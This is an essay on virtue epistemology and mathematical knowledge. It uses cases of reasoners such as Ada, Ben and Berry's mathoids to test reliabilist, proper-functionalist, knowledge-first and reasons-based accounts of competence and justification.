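3. Ben has a settled disposition to accept whatever passes his check. When he is alert and the claim is a polynomial identity of degree at most 19, this disposition leads him to the truth.
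4. If dealing with such identities is the right situation, Ben has a competence, and his belief in the formula for cubes is true because he exercised it.
5. His belief is therefore apt, which means that he knows the formula.

If the right situation is thinking about whole numbers in general, Ben lacks the competence. The definition does not determine which situation is right.

Darkness is part of the archer's surroundings, whereas a polynomial's degree is part of the claim itself, but Sosa's earlier definition allows for this difference because it limits each virtue to a field of claims. If sight can be a virtue without covering thousand-sided figures, Ben's check could be one without covering primes. Ada and Ben would then share a virtue with respect to identities of low degree. Only Ada has an argument that covers every n, but this would just be a difference in the ground of their virtue,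 like the difference between the ball and the cylinder.

| Person | Seat | Where it leads to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | A habit of following valid rules | Everywhere |
| Ben | A habit of accepting whatever holds in twenty cases | Identities of low degree |
| Cleo | The same check, combined with the fact about roots | Everywhere, since she uses the check only where it works |
| Mathoids | A conviction that Fermat's last theorem is true | Everywhere |

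On this definition, the mathoids have a competence in any situation, because their disposition is stable and Fermat's last theorem is true in every situation. Ichikawa and Jarvis argue that if the mathoids are still unjustified, a competence must be more than a reliable disposition. A virtue reliabilist can avoid this conclusion only by accepting that the mathoids are justified.

Sosa tried to exclude virtues that are too narrow by requiring that a justified person not be grossly defective at finding the truth compared with a relevant group, normally humanity. According to *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, someone could be defective because she is seldom right, or because she is right only in a very restricted field or environment, or under relatively infrequent conditions. Ben is right about far fewer general claims than people who can prove things, so he seems defective compared with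 them, though not compared with his classmates. The mathoids are better than almost everyone at recognising that Fermat's last theorem is true, so the comparison counts in their favour.

Siscoe, in *No Work for a Theory of Epistemic Dispositions*, illustrates this dependence on a group with an example from John Hawthorne and David Manley. Gulliver says that Lilliputian chairs are very fragile. The Lilliputians compare the chairs with their neighbours' shoddy ones and say that they aren't fragile at all. Both seem to be right. Similarly, Ben's classmates might truly call him a competent judge of formulas while mathematicians truly deny it. This may be how people use the word "competent", but it does not explain why the mathematicians' standard should decide whether Ben knows the formula. Siscoe concludes that dispositions do nothing to repair process reliabilism on any of the main theories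 of dispositions. The criticism is aimed at Sosa's earlier work, and Siscoe notes that Sosa now relies more on competences and abilities than on dispositions in general.

Sosa can still rank Cleo above Ben in another way. He distinguishes animal knowledge, which requires only apt belief, from reflective knowledge, which also requires the belief to fit coherently into the person's view of her own thinking. Cleo can explain why her check works, so she has reflective knowledge, while Ben might have only animal knowledge. But coherence is fairly easy. Ben could believe that whatever holds in twenty cases always holds, and his perfect record at school would seem to confirm it. Ada cannot explain why induction is reliable without using induction or something equivalent to it.

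### Greco and the careless student

John Greco also thinks of knowledge as success through ability, but he requires the ability to be part of the person's character. In *The problem of strange and fleeting processes*, Greco (2010) imagines someone with a rare brain lesion that reliably causes her to believe she has a brain lesion. Her belief is true, but Greco thinks she doesn't know it. In another of his examples, a careless student picks an algorithm on a whim during a mathematics test. The algorithm happens to be correct, so following it is a reliable process. But he doesn't understand why it is correct and could just as easily have picked a wrong one, so he doesn't know the answer.

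Greco's explanation is that these processes do not belong to the person's cognitive character, the stable and connected dispositions by which she forms her beliefs. Palermos develops the idea of connection in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*. A process is strange if it conflicts with the rest of a person's thinking, so that she would reject its results from her own point of view. If it is properly integrated, her other abilities will enable her to notice when something goes wrong. Palermos argues that she can then be justified merely by having no doubts about how she reached her belief, even if she can offer no reasons for it.

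Like the careless student, Ben does not understand why his procedure gives the right answer. But he did not choose it on a whim. He has used it for years, it depends on his skill at arithmetic, and he builds on its results. His other abilities could alert him to the fault in his check, but only if he considered a claim like "every whole number is below 20", and he never has a reason to at school. The mathoids' conviction is even better integrated, since they have built on it from childhood and nothing they know conflicts with it. Stability alone does not rule out the brain lesion either, since a lesion could last a lifetime.

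Palermos adds that beliefs should be true because they respond to the facts. In an example adapted from Duncan Pritchard, Hercules forms his belief about the weather by tossing a coin, and Zeus changes the weather to match, to spare him embarrassment. Ben's teachers also protect him, by setting only exercises that suit his method, but they do not change any facts about numbers. Ben's beliefs at school do respond to the facts, since his check rejects an identity if a textbook misprints it.

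Greco could deny that Ben is right because of his ability. A review of Greco's *Achieving Knowledge* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that an ability rarely leads to a true belief without help from the surroundings, so Greco has to pick out the ability as the important cause. People do something similar when they blame a fire on whoever knocked over the candle, although the fire also needed oxygen. In Ben's case, the important cause could be his curriculum. But people ignore the oxygen largely because it is always there, and the curriculum is just as ordinary to anyone who has only known Ben's school. Which cause seems important therefore depends on what one regards as normal.

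The same review discusses whether Greco's abilities require only a good rate of success or also the power to discriminate. Ben cannot distinguish the true formula for cubes from the false one that first fails at n = 20, so he would lack an ability that required discrimination. But according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a single fake barn in a county of real ones might then deprive a driver of the ability to recognise barns. Few people can spot a good counterfeit, so perhaps nobody would know that a twenty-dollar bill was genuine. A reliabilist who demanded discrimination only in mathematics would come very close to requiring that a method of proof never lead from truth to falsehood, and the mathoids meet that requirement.

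### What a record of right answers leaves open

Ben's disposition is easy to identify because it is part of the story. In life, people have to infer a person's competence from what she has done. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a famous example of how little this settles. Suppose someone has done many additions, but only with numbers below 57. Kripke defines an operation called "quus":

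x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who suggests that she has always meant quus by "plus", so she should have answered 5 to be consistent. All her earlier additions fit both interpretations. The sceptic challenges her to find a fact about herself that shows she meant addition.

The true formula for sums of cubes and the one that first fails at n = 20 are like plus and quus in that they agree in every case Ben tries. Ada and Ben may also have accepted the same identities and rejected the same misprints. Their records would then fit both a competence to prove general claims about whole numbers and a habit that works only when the degree is low. Someone who had only those records could not tell which of them had the competence.

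The natural reply is that competence depends on what a person would do in new cases as well as on what she has done. Ben would accept that n² + n + 41 is always prime and Ada would not, so they have different dispositions even if their records match. Cases outside the school help determine which disposition Ben has, but that does not show that they should count when we measure how reliable it is. The same argument would make human eyesight unreliable in daylight, since a full description of it includes how badly people see in the dark, and few would accept that conclusion.

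Kripke argued that dispositions don't answer the sceptic, partly because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose someone regularly forgets to carry when she adds long numbers. If her dispositions alone determine which operation she is performing, she is performing some other operation perfectly rather than adding badly. We can call her answers mistakes only if we already have a reason to think she is trying to add.

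A virtue reliabilist wants to say that Ada has a competence to follow valid rules and that her slips are occasional failures to exercise it properly. But someone could instead treat the slips as part of a slightly different competence. Alston suggested testing people on other cases to find out which rule they are following, but the results would not show by themselves which answers are slips. One can accept this point and still reject the sceptic's conclusion that there is no fact about what a person means. A competence must set a standard for its own exercise, and a disposition to give certain answers does not seem to be enough to set one.

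### Errors of competence

Ichikawa and Jarvis have a separate argument against making competences fundamental, which would apply even if someone solved the range problem. It concerns propositional justification, which a person can have for a belief without holding it. A virtue theorist can explain this justification by what the person is able to do. Suppose someone who can multiply makes a mistake and gets the wrong product. This is a performance error, because he has the competence but fails to exercise it properly. He has justification for believing the right answer because he could have reached it by using his competence.

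Some failures are instead errors of competence, in which a person lacks the competence she needs. Suppose a person understands the statement "if it rains, it rains" and considers whether it is true, but remains undecided. Ichikawa and Jarvis think that she is less than fully rational, because she ought to believe it. If she is undecided because she lacks the competence to recognise that it is true, the virtue theorist's explanation fails, because the person had no such competence to use.

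Ichikawa and Jarvis's main example is Jack, who regrets failing a university course on the philosophy of time. A man with outstanding credentials offers to build him a time machine for a large fee. Jack could then go back and give his younger self the exam answers, so that he will no longer have failed. He knows that salespeople sometimes promise too much, so he decides to wait and see. Ichikawa and Jarvis hold that changing the past in this way is incoherent and that a fully rational person would believe it will not happen, but Jack cannot see the problem. They invite readers who find the story coherent to substitute an incoherent one.

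Sosa's second-order competence does not explain what is wrong with Jack. He reasons so badly about time that staying undecided is the best he can do, so he is managing his risks well. In one sense, though, he still ought to believe that the past cannot change. Since he has no competence that would lead him to this belief, Ichikawa and Jarvis conclude that competences cannot fully explain justification.

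Ichikawa and Jarvis make a similar argument about reasoning. Magdalena and Brendan Balcerak Jackson describe Fozzy, who doesn't know whether there are any talking green creatures. He supposes that Kermit is one and infers that such creatures exist. He then drops the supposition and concludes that if Kermit is a talking green creature, there are talking green creatures. The Balcerak Jacksons believe that this reasoning creates Fozzy's justification for his conclusion. Ichikawa and Jarvis reply with Beauregard, who considers the same conclusion without going through the reasoning and remains undecided. He ought to believe it too, so the justification must have been there before the reasoning. By the same argument, Ada had propositional justification for the formula for cubes before her proof, which enabled her to believe the formula in the right way.

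A virtue theorist could deny that Jack has any justification for a belief he could not properly form. On this view, saying that he ought to reject the offer just means that the offer is incoherent. Ichikawa and Jarvis acknowledge that some philosophers dislike their use of the term "propositional justification", but insist that Jack's position is a matter of rationality whatever one calls it. This is convincing for "if it rains, it rains", since someone who could not accept that would seem to have something wrong with her thinking, but it is less convincing for hard theorems. On their view, any failure to accept an a priori truth shows a limitation in a person's rationality, so mathematicians who were undecided about Fermat's last theorem before Wiles proved it were also less than fully rational.

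Elia Zardini suggested another reply, which Ichikawa and Jarvis mention in a note. A virtue theorist could appeal to types of competence that a person lacks but might have had. On this view, Jack ought to believe that the past cannot change, because a suitable type of competence would lead him to that belief. Ichikawa and Jarvis call the idea intriguing and leave it for others to develop.

The main difficulty with this view is deciding which reliable dispositions count as types of competence. For almost any truth, there could be someone with a reliable disposition to believe it. If every such disposition were a type of competence, clairvoyance like Norman's would be one, and everyone would have justification for believing that the President is in New York whenever he is there. A virtue theorist could exclude clairvoyance by requiring that the competence work only on evidence the person already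 has. She would then need to explain what makes a response to evidence competent. She could not appeal to reliability alone, since Ben's response to his twenty cases is reliable at school.

### Whether an ability has to be reliable

Sosa and Greco assume that knowledge requires a reliable ability. Turri argues in *Unreliable Knowledge* that it does not. Achievements in general don't require reliable abilities, and knowledge is an intellectual achievement, so we should expect the same of knowledge unless there is a special reason not to. Ted Williams, whom Turri considers the best baseball hitter ever, got a hit only about four times in ten even in his best season. The hockey player Alexander Ovechkin scored 269 goals from 2,159 shots between 2005 and 2010, about one in eight. A baby's first two steps are also an achievement, even though he will probably fall over the next time he tries. None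 of these successes is just luck, because a person can succeed through a weak ability.

Turri's other argument concerns inference to the best explanation. Suppose one explanation of some evidence has a 49 per cent chance of being right and fifty-one rivals have a 1 per cent chance each. The first is by far the best, but it is slightly more likely to be false than true. Turri thinks someone who accepts it can know it if it is true. He cites Gregory House, the brilliant doctor in a television series, who usually gets a patient's diagnosis wrong two or three times before getting it right. Turri holds that House then knows what the patient has, although his method usually gives the wrong answer.

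An objector might mention someone who has inside information that a lottery ticket has a 30 per cent chance of winning and correctly guesses that it will win, but does not seem to know it. Turri answers that requiring reliability does not solve such problems either, since many reliabilists agree that someone with an ordinary ticket does not know that it will lose, even at odds of 999,999 to 1.

Dixon replies in *Reliable Knowledge* that some achievements require reliability. Winning an archery tournament, for example, often requires hitting the target consistently. If Turri means only that some achievements do not require reliability, he has not shown that knowledge is one of them. Turri had tried to avoid this objection by treating his premise as a claim about what is typical, like the claim that humans do not have eleven fingers. Dixon thinks Turri gives too few examples to establish what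 is typical of achievements.

In Dixon's view, House is exceptionally good at thinking of diagnoses worth testing, but he does not know that one is correct until a test confirms it or the treatment works. Dixon compares him with Ashley, a professional singer who can name a single note on the piano almost half the time. There are twelve possible notes, and when she is wrong she is never more than a half-step away. She hears a D flat and correctly names it, but nobody has yet told her she is right. Dixon thinks she does not know which note it was, and that the only explanation is that her ability is unreliable.

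Ashley is a good counterexample to the claim that any success through a real ability is knowledge, since her ability is far better than chance. Dixon goes further and concludes that unreliable knowledge is impossible, which a few examples cannot establish. But the description of House is plausible, and without that example Turri's argument depends mainly on the comparison with sport and other practical achievements.

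Turri also suggests a weaker requirement than reliability, that the ability be trustworthy, meaning that it is appropriate to rely on it. It makes sense to rely on a doctor who is right 30 per cent of the time if there are a hundred possible diagnoses and no other doctor is right even 15 per cent of the time.

This would help Ada with long proofs. At the slip rate assumed earlier, she will probably slip somewhere in a proof of 1,000 steps. If she completes one without a slip, Turri could say she knows the theorem, provided nobody else would do much better. Dixon would presumably say she does not know it until someone has checked the proof, which is closer to what mathematicians expect of one another.

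But if knowledge does not require reliability, it is harder to explain why Ben lacks knowledge, even after he leaves school and begins to accept falsehoods about primes. He still has some ability to recognise true identities, and he uses it when he accepts the formula for cubes. One could say that relying on Ben is inappropriate when Ada is available, but he might be the best person to ask at a school where nobody can prove anything.

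## Competences understood in other ways

Jack ought to believe that the past cannot change, although he has no competence that would lead him to believe it. Ichikawa and Jarvis conclude from such cases that competences can explain only part of justification. On their hybrid view, the content of a claim determines whether people have justification to believe it, and a person's competence determines whether she believes it well. They also take the mathoids to show that a competence must be more than a reliable disposition. They only tentatively sketch what more it could be, but other philosophers have developed fuller accounts.

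### The hybrid view

Ichikawa and Jarvis hold that a claim is the claim it is partly because of what accepting it rationally commits a thinker to. For example, anyone who accepts that Kermit is green is rationally committed to accepting that something is green. Ichikawa and Jarvis do not explain this commitment by anything more basic. They call a claim a rational necessity if a rational thinker is committed to it whatever else she accepts. "If it rains, it rains" is an example, and they treat hard theorems of logic and arithmetic in the same way. Everyone always has propositional justification for a rational necessity, however badly they reason.

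This accounts for what Jack ought to believe. But because he reasons so badly about time, he is also in a sense right to wait, and a theory based only on the content of the claim can't explain that. It also can't explain why Ada believes the formula for cubes well and a guesser believes it badly.

One could try to explain this difference by causes instead of competences. If smoke gives someone justification to believe that there is a fire, perhaps her belief is well founded when the smoke causes it. But Ichikawa and Jarvis point out that anything at all is enough for propositional justification of a rational necessity. That makes it hard to say which causes are the right ones and why a guess is not among them. Even a good cause can produce a belief in a bad way. A student might be so relieved to reach the last line of a proof that she would have believed anything she found there.

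On the hybrid view, Ada, Ben, Cleo and the guesser all have the same justification to believe the formula, and only their competences can distinguish them. A theory of competence should explain why Ada's way of believing is better than Ben's, not just restate that it is. It should also not be so demanding that ordinary reasoners and children have hardly any justified beliefs.

### Competence as a primitive

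The simplest option Ichikawa and Jarvis mention is that some psychological tendencies are competences and others are not, with no deeper explanation of why. Someone who holds this view can say that Ada and Cleo have a competence and that Ben and the mathoids do not.

Every theory leaves something unexplained, and Ichikawa and Jarvis already accept primitive rational connections between claims. But they admit that a second primitive would be unsatisfying. Someone who thinks that the mathoids are competent could adopt the same theory and draw the line elsewhere, and the two sides could then appeal only to their intuitions. Berry asked for a principled difference between accepting Fermat's last theorem and accepting 0 + 1 = 1 when both are accepted without argument. Someone who calls the difference primitive insists that there is one without saying what it is. The proposal avoids demanding too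 much of children only because its defender is free to count their tendencies as competences.

### Success in life at large

Ichikawa and Jarvis are more hopeful about connecting competence with flourishing. On this proposal, a stable disposition to form and maintain beliefs is a competence only if it is reliable and also integrated with the person's capacity to deal successfully with her wider surroundings. Greco required the disposition to fit in with the rest of a person's thinking, whereas this proposal requires it to contribute to her practical success, generally but not on every occasion. Ada's belief in the formula for cubes may never be useful to her, but her ability to reason deductively helps her to plan a journey or find a fault in a machine.

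The mathoids' convictions seem tacked on by comparison. They let the mathoids prove theorems quickly but have little to do with the rest of their lives. This gives the verdict Ichikawa and Jarvis want without demanding much of children, who learn to count partly because it helps them get what they want.

This proposal has a range problem of its own, because its verdict on Ben depends on how much we count as his wider surroundings. His check has brought him good marks and has never caused him trouble. If only his school counts, the check contributes to his success, but if he might one day design bridges, his habit of treating twenty successful tests as a guarantee could be disastrous.

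Elia Zardini pointed out that the mathoids' abilities could also be far better integrated with their practical success. A colony of mathoids might, for example, live by engineering and use its implanted theorems every day. Ichikawa and Jarvis accept that this might well affect whether the mathoids have a competence. But these mathoids could give no better argument for Fermat's last theorem than Berry's original mathoids could. Anyone who objected to the original mathoids because they had no argument should therefore object to the engineers too.

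The doctoroids raise a further difficulty, because their medical convictions are useful from the start. A doctoroid can help his first patient by warning that smoking causes cancer, so on this proposal he seems to have a better claim to competence than the mathoids do. Yet people who think the mathoids need a proof will presumably also think that he needs some evidence. The usefulness of a disposition may be a good reason to have it without being what justifies the resulting beliefs.

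### What an ability is for

A badly malformed heart may be unable to pump blood, but pumping blood is still what it is supposed to do. Graham (2023) uses such examples in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions* to distinguish functions from dispositions. Hearts are as strongly disposed to make a noise as to pump blood, but only pumping explains why animals have them. So a function, unlike a mere disposition, sets a standard that its bearer can fail to meet. If Ada's ability to reason has a function, her slips can be failures to perform it rather than part of some slightly different ability.

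Proper functionalists explain knowledge or justification in these terms. Alvin Plantinga's version is the best known, and Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* illustrates it with an ageing forest ranger who is losing his hearing. He can no longer hear his wind chimes, but he sometimes hallucinates their sound. On one such occasion he concludes that the wind is blowing. It is, and it is ringing the chimes that he can't hear. Plantinga thinks that the ranger doesn't know this because his hearing is malfunctioning. Roughly, Plantinga requires four things of a belief:

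1. The faculties that produce it are working properly.
2. Those faculties have the production of true beliefs as their aim.
3. Their design is good, so that beliefs they produce in suitable surroundings are very likely to be true.
4. The person is in surroundings of that kind.

Michael Bergmann explains justification using the first three conditions but not the fourth. On his account, Renée's beliefs remain justified because her faculties are working as they should, even though a demon has taken her out of the surroundings that suit them.

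Plantinga argued that only a conscious designer could give anything its functions. Graham (2011), in *Intelligent Design and Selective History*, replied that Plantinga had treated all functions as if they were the functions of artefacts. On Graham's own view, set out in *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012), a process has the function of reliably forming true beliefs if it persists partly because it has done so. Natural selection is one source of such functions, as Ruth Millikan had proposed, but not the only one. In *Warrant, functions, history*, Graham describes a four-year-old learning to tie his shoes. The child tries various movements and keeps those that work. His parents' praise is one of his rewards, but the function of the skill he acquires is to tie shoes.

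Ben could have learned his check this way, by trying shortcuts and keeping one that worked. On Graham's account, the check would then have the function of reliably forming true beliefs. The normal conditions for using it would be those in which he learned it, which were exercises of low degree.

Graham distinguishes five grades of warrant, a term he uses for roughly what other philosophers call justification. Each grade keeps the requirements of the one before and adds another:

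1. The believer acquired the process normally, it is working normally, and it has the function of reliably forming true beliefs, which it does in normal conditions.
2. The process is now in normal conditions.
3. The belief is true because the process worked normally in those conditions.
4. The person could not easily have formed a false belief through the process in her circumstances.
5. Any belief with that content that came from the process would be true in every possible world.

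At school, Ben's belief in the formula for cubes reaches the highest grade. His check is working as it always has, in the conditions in which he learned it, and the formula could not have been false. His later belief that n² + n + 41 is always prime still reaches the lowest grade, because he has only left normal conditions without noticing, much like Renée. Graham could say that the lowest grade is not worth much, or that what Ben could learn from the number 20 defeats it. Neither reply affects Ben's belief about cubes, which on this account seems to have as much warrant as Ada's.

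Ben's check persists because of its success with school exercises. He has had no successes with other claims that could give it the wider function of finding out what is true of all whole numbers. This counts against a proper functionalist who insists that the check has that function and that school exercises are too special to be its normal conditions.

The mathoids' case depends on whether a designer can give a person new functions by altering her mind. If choosing their convictions deliberately counts as design, the convictions seem to meet Plantinga's conditions. Graham rules out such cases by requiring that the person acquire the process normally. A surgeon may have designed the device in Truetemp's head to detect the temperature, but that does not give it a function for Truetemp, so it gives his beliefs no warrant.

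The same reasoning excludes the mathoids in first grade, but it may not exclude them as adults. Graham now prefers a theory on which a part of an organism has a function if it helps to maintain the organism and persists partly for that reason. On this theory, a part can acquire a function fairly quickly, even if the organism has no ancestors. If the mathoids' convictions helped them to survive, and persisted for that reason, the convictions could acquire a function by the time the mathoids grew up. An adult mathoid might then be justified in believing Fermat's last theorem, although she was not justified as a child, when the theorem seemed just as obvious to her and she could say just as much in its support.

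A standard objection to proper functionalism also concerns history. In the imagined case, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates a perfect duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. This Swampman has no designer and no ancestors, but many philosophers, including Sosa, think he could soon have justified beliefs. Graham replies that Swampman's faculties could acquire functions quickly, and that his first beliefs would be worse than Davidson's in any case. Swampman would seem to remember a life he never had, and he would not have reasoned his way to any of his beliefs.

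Graham's reply is convincing about the opinions Swampman starts with. But suppose that lightning creates a duplicate of Ada, and the duplicate then works through the proof about cubes. She reaches her belief by reasoning, and each of her steps is as good as Ada's. If she has no justification until her faculties have been useful for long enough, then something other than the quality of her reasoning explains why Ada is justified and she is not. Graham doubts that such a creature would have a mind at first, which avoids the problem but is controversial.

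Proper function explains how a competence can set a standard, and it requires little of thinkers. Graham counts higher animals and small children among those with warranted beliefs. But when a bad method has a good history, the account gives no reason to rank Ada above Ben.

### A competence to know

Sosa and Greco count a belief as successful if it is true. Some other philosophers hold that it is successful only if it is knowledge, and that the relevant competence is a competence to know. Lisa Miracchi identifies knowledge with the exercise of such a competence, and Christoph Kelp identifies it with belief that succeeds through such a competence. Both views belong to a wider movement, which *Knowledge-First Epistemology* describes as analysing the central notions of epistemology in terms of knowledge.

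One of Miracchi's cases shows why someone might want this change. A man sees a sheepdog in a field, takes it for a sheep, and believes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, and the dog would not be there without it. His true belief comes from his eyesight and is connected with the facts, but he doesn't know that there is a sheep. Sosa may be able to handle the case by requiring that the man's experience represent the dog correctly. Miracchi instead denies that knowledge should be explained by an ability to reach true beliefs.

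The change removes one argument in Ben's favour. Suppose he forms 300 true beliefs with his check at school. If true belief counts as success, he scores 300 out of 300. If only knowledge counts and he knows none of these formulas, he scores 0, and no choice of range could improve that. But someone who thinks he does know them will still give him 300. We must therefore decide whether Ben knows before we can find out whether he has a competence to know, and the same holds for the mathoids. Philosophers who put knowledge first don't promise to explain it in other terms, so this isn't necessarily a problem for them, but it does mean that their theory restates the difference between Ada and Ben.

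Some knowledge-first theories of justification avoid the word "competence" but have the same limitation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification* describes Williamson's proposal that a belief is justified only if it is knowledge. This excludes every justified false belief, and also Kempe's belief in his conclusion, which was true but not knowledge. Alexander Bird's weaker proposal is that a judgement is justified if someone with the same mental states could make the corresponding judgement and know it to be true. Ben and his twin at the other school then have the same status, which is an advantage. But the dispute is about whether anyone who reasoned as they do could know the formula.

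*Knowing Without Having the Competence to Do So* presents a case in which a person knows something but lacks the competence to know it. She deduces a conclusion from premises she knows, but the deduction is so long and hard that she would usually make a mistake. This time she makes none, so she seems to know the conclusion. Ada is in this position when she completes a 1,000-step proof, because at the slip rate assumed earlier she would usually slip somewhere in it.

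Kelp argued that some goals cannot be reached without competence. For example, an official can marry a couple only by conducting the ceremony competently. The reply is that a forgetful official who usually leaves out some essential words may once get them all right, and the couple are then married. A better defence might be to locate Ada's competence in the single steps, where she seldom slips, and to say that her knowledge carries over from each step to the next. But then she could know the conclusion without a competence to complete such proofs.

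In *Skill* (2017), Stanley and Williamson also hold that knowledge depends on skill. An outfielder, for example, knows where a ball will land through his skill at fielding. Williamson has suggested that a priori knowledge often comes from skills that people develop in perception and then use in imagination. Someone might learn that all crimson things are red by imagining a crimson thing and judging its colour as she would if she saw it.

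Practice may be another difference between the mathoids and everyone else. Children count real objects before they do sums in their heads, so their belief that 0 + 1 = 1 could come from a skill they have practised. The mathoids' conviction about Fermat's last theorem did not come from practice. But Ichikawa and Jarvis argue against Williamson that some thinkers might be born to develop skills that others acquire through experience, and be no less rational for it. They imagine a person who can tell crimson from brown without having looked at colour samples. If she is as competent as someone who had to learn, the mathoids' lack of practice does not by itself count against them.

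### Responding to reasons

Someone who believes there is a fire because she sees smoke is responding to a reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan hold that a belief is justified if the person has a sufficient reason for it and believes it for that reason. On their view, reasons are facts, and a person has a fact as a reason if she is in a position to know it.

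Cleo has two facts that together prove the formula, the twenty matches and the limit on the number of roots. Ben believes the formula only because of the matches. He may be in a position to know the limit on roots, since he could perhaps follow its proof if someone showed it to him. If so, he has a sufficient reason too, but he doesn't believe the formula for that reason. The account therefore ranks Cleo above Ben without counting anyone's successes.

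However, this account needs a suitable view of what makes a reason sufficient. If Ichikawa and Jarvis are right that anything at all gives people propositional justification for a rational necessity, the twenty matches are already enough. A defender would have to add that the person must respond to whatever connects her reason with her conclusion. We can test this by asking what her confidence depends on. Cleo would lose her confidence if she learned that the degree was 20, but Ben would not.

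This test uses claims from outside Ben's school to find out what he is responding to, not to calculate how often he is right, so it doesn't bring back the range problem. Eyesight doesn't fail the test just because it works badly in the dark, since people usually notice that it is dark and become less confident. The man who looks at a barn is a harder case. He would be just as confident if he were surrounded by facades, so he isn't responding to their absence either, yet in ordinary places he seems justified. The test is therefore too strict for perception, but it is much more reasonable as a test of whether someone has proved a claim about every whole number.

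The account also handles Ada's long proof well. According to *Knowing Without Having the Competence to Do So*, a deduction can be competent because the rules of logic guide it on that occasion, even if the person is not generally good at long deductions. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio similarly suggests that a competent act need not come from a standing competence, and that responding to the situation in the right way and for the right reasons may be enough. Ada does this when she completes 1,000 steps without a slip.

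The account also doesn't require people to be able to state their reasons. A chicken-sexer responds to features of the chick that he can't describe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* reports that many philosophers credit children and animals with knowledge from perception and memory, although they lack the concepts needed to think about what supports that knowledge.

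It is less helpful with the mathoids, who have no further reason for believing Fermat's last theorem, just as most people have none for believing that 0 + 1 = 1. The theorem is itself a fact, so it could count as a reason if the mathoids were in a position to know it. But the account was supposed to help decide whether they are in that position. Saying that some truths need a further reason and others don't would return us to the search for a principled list of basic steps.

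### Understanding why a step works

Cleo's advantage over Ben is most naturally described as understanding, since she can explain why twenty cases are enough for one kind of claim and not for another. Perhaps a competence with a method includes a grasp of why it works. This would explain why her belief is better than Ben's even at his school, where both are always right, without reference to how either would do elsewhere.

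What a person has to understand is why her steps support the theorem, which is less than understanding why the theorem is true. Ada's induction establishes that the sum of the first n cubes is a square, but it may leave her wondering why. A different argument is more illuminating. Let Tₙ be the sum of the first n whole numbers, n(n + 1)/2. Then:

Tₙ − Tₙ₋₁ = n and Tₙ + Tₙ₋₁ = n²

Multiplying these together gives Tₙ² − Tₙ₋₁² = n³. Each cube is therefore the difference between one of these squares and the next, so the first n cubes add up to Tₙ².

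Many mathematicians would prefer this proof. *Virtue Theory of Mathematical Practices*, by Aberdein, Rittberg and Tanswell, discusses the work of David Corfield, who argues that understanding is the goal of mathematics as a tradition. He suggests that otherwise it would make little sense for mathematicians to look for more explanatory proofs of results they have already established. But Ada was justified in believing the formula before she saw the second proof, so the search for understanding can continue after justification is complete.

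A person also can't understand every step in terms of others. Cleo explains her check by a fact about roots, and that fact by dividing polynomials, but eventually she relies on rules such as modus ponens, which she can't defend without using them. So the requirement would have to apply only to steps that simpler steps explain. Ben's check, restricted to low degrees, is such a step. Fermat's last theorem seems to be another, since Wiles derived it from simpler principles, and the mathoids don't understand his derivation well enough to produce it. But this lack of understanding counts against them only if some principles are simpler in a way that matters to every thinker. A mathoid finds the theorem as simple as anything else in arithmetic, and philosophers have had great difficulty explaining why her order of simplicity is wrong.

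Understanding is also too demanding as a general condition on justified belief. Most children who carry a digit when they add do not know why the procedure works, and many adults do not know why long multiplication works. They are surely still justified in believing their answers. One explanation is that they learned the procedure from people who had good reason to trust it. If Ben's teacher knew the fact about roots and told him that twenty cases were enough for every exercise in the book, he could rely on her in the same way. He would then be justified in believing the formula for cubes, although he still could not prove it himself. Understanding therefore seems necessary for treating the check as one's own proof, but not for every justified use of it.

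### Finding and correcting mistakes

Good mathematicians also notice when something has gone wrong and correct it. George Pólya listed three moral qualities that a mathematician needs, which Aberdein and colleagues interpret as virtues. Intellectual courage is the readiness to revise any belief, and intellectual honesty is the willingness to change a belief when there is a compelling reason to. Wise restraint is not changing beliefs without good reason, since nobody has time to examine everything.

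Suppose a classmate shows Ben that the identity of degree 20 fails at n = 20. If he is honest in Pólya's sense, he will stop treating the check as a proof, rather than merely add this identity to a list of exceptions. But he could have all three qualities and still use the check today, because nobody has yet given him a reason to doubt it. The qualities make him more likely to become a competent mathematician, but they don't make him one already.

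Fenner Tanswell connects character more closely with proof. He compares a written proof to a recipe for reasoning, which a person has to carry out with suitable rigour to gain knowledge from the proof. Rigour is then a quality of the mathematician as well as of the written proof. This view fits Ben and Cleo, who may hand in identical pages although only Cleo reasons rigorously from the matches to the conclusion. It doesn't yet explain what makes her reasoning rigorous, and the obvious answer is that she uses the fact about roots.

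How mathematicians talk gives the idea some support. In a study that Aberdein and colleagues describe, Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked more than 250 mathematicians to think of a proof and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. The ratings for "careful", "precise", "meticulous" and "rigorous" tended to be correlated, and some of these words describe people as readily as proofs. This is evidence about what mathematicians value, but it can't establish that such qualities justify their beliefs.

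An ability to correct mistakes can also make a person more reliable. Suppose Ada rereads her proofs and catches nine out of ten of her slips. The chance that a given step still contains a slip falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and the chance that a proof of 1,000 steps contains none rises from 0.37 to about 0.90. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* discusses Jeremy Avigad's account of other strategies that allow mathematicians to write informal proofs that meet their standards of rigour.

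A reliabilist can count this improvement in Ada's favour, but it does not explain all of her advantage over Ben. By rereading his work, he can find only arithmetic mistakes, and at school these never lead him to a false formula. He has no way of discovering that his final step was bad. Ada can examine each of her inferences separately and ask whether it holds in general. Even if she never finds a mistake, this gives her a control over her reasoning that Ben doesn't have over his.

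Berry's mathoids find only truths obvious, so we have to imagine a mistake to see whether they could correct it. Euler conjectured that a fifth power is never the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. Suppose the engineers had implanted this conjecture before anyone discovered that it was false. The mathoids could still do the following sum:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. A mathoid who checked this would presumably give up the conjecture, just as a person who adds 2 and 3 and gets 6 gives up the answer when she counts again. The mathoids can therefore correct a false conviction once they have a counterexample. Before that, they could examine it only by trying cases or deriving it from other convictions of the same kind, and most people are in a similar position with induction.

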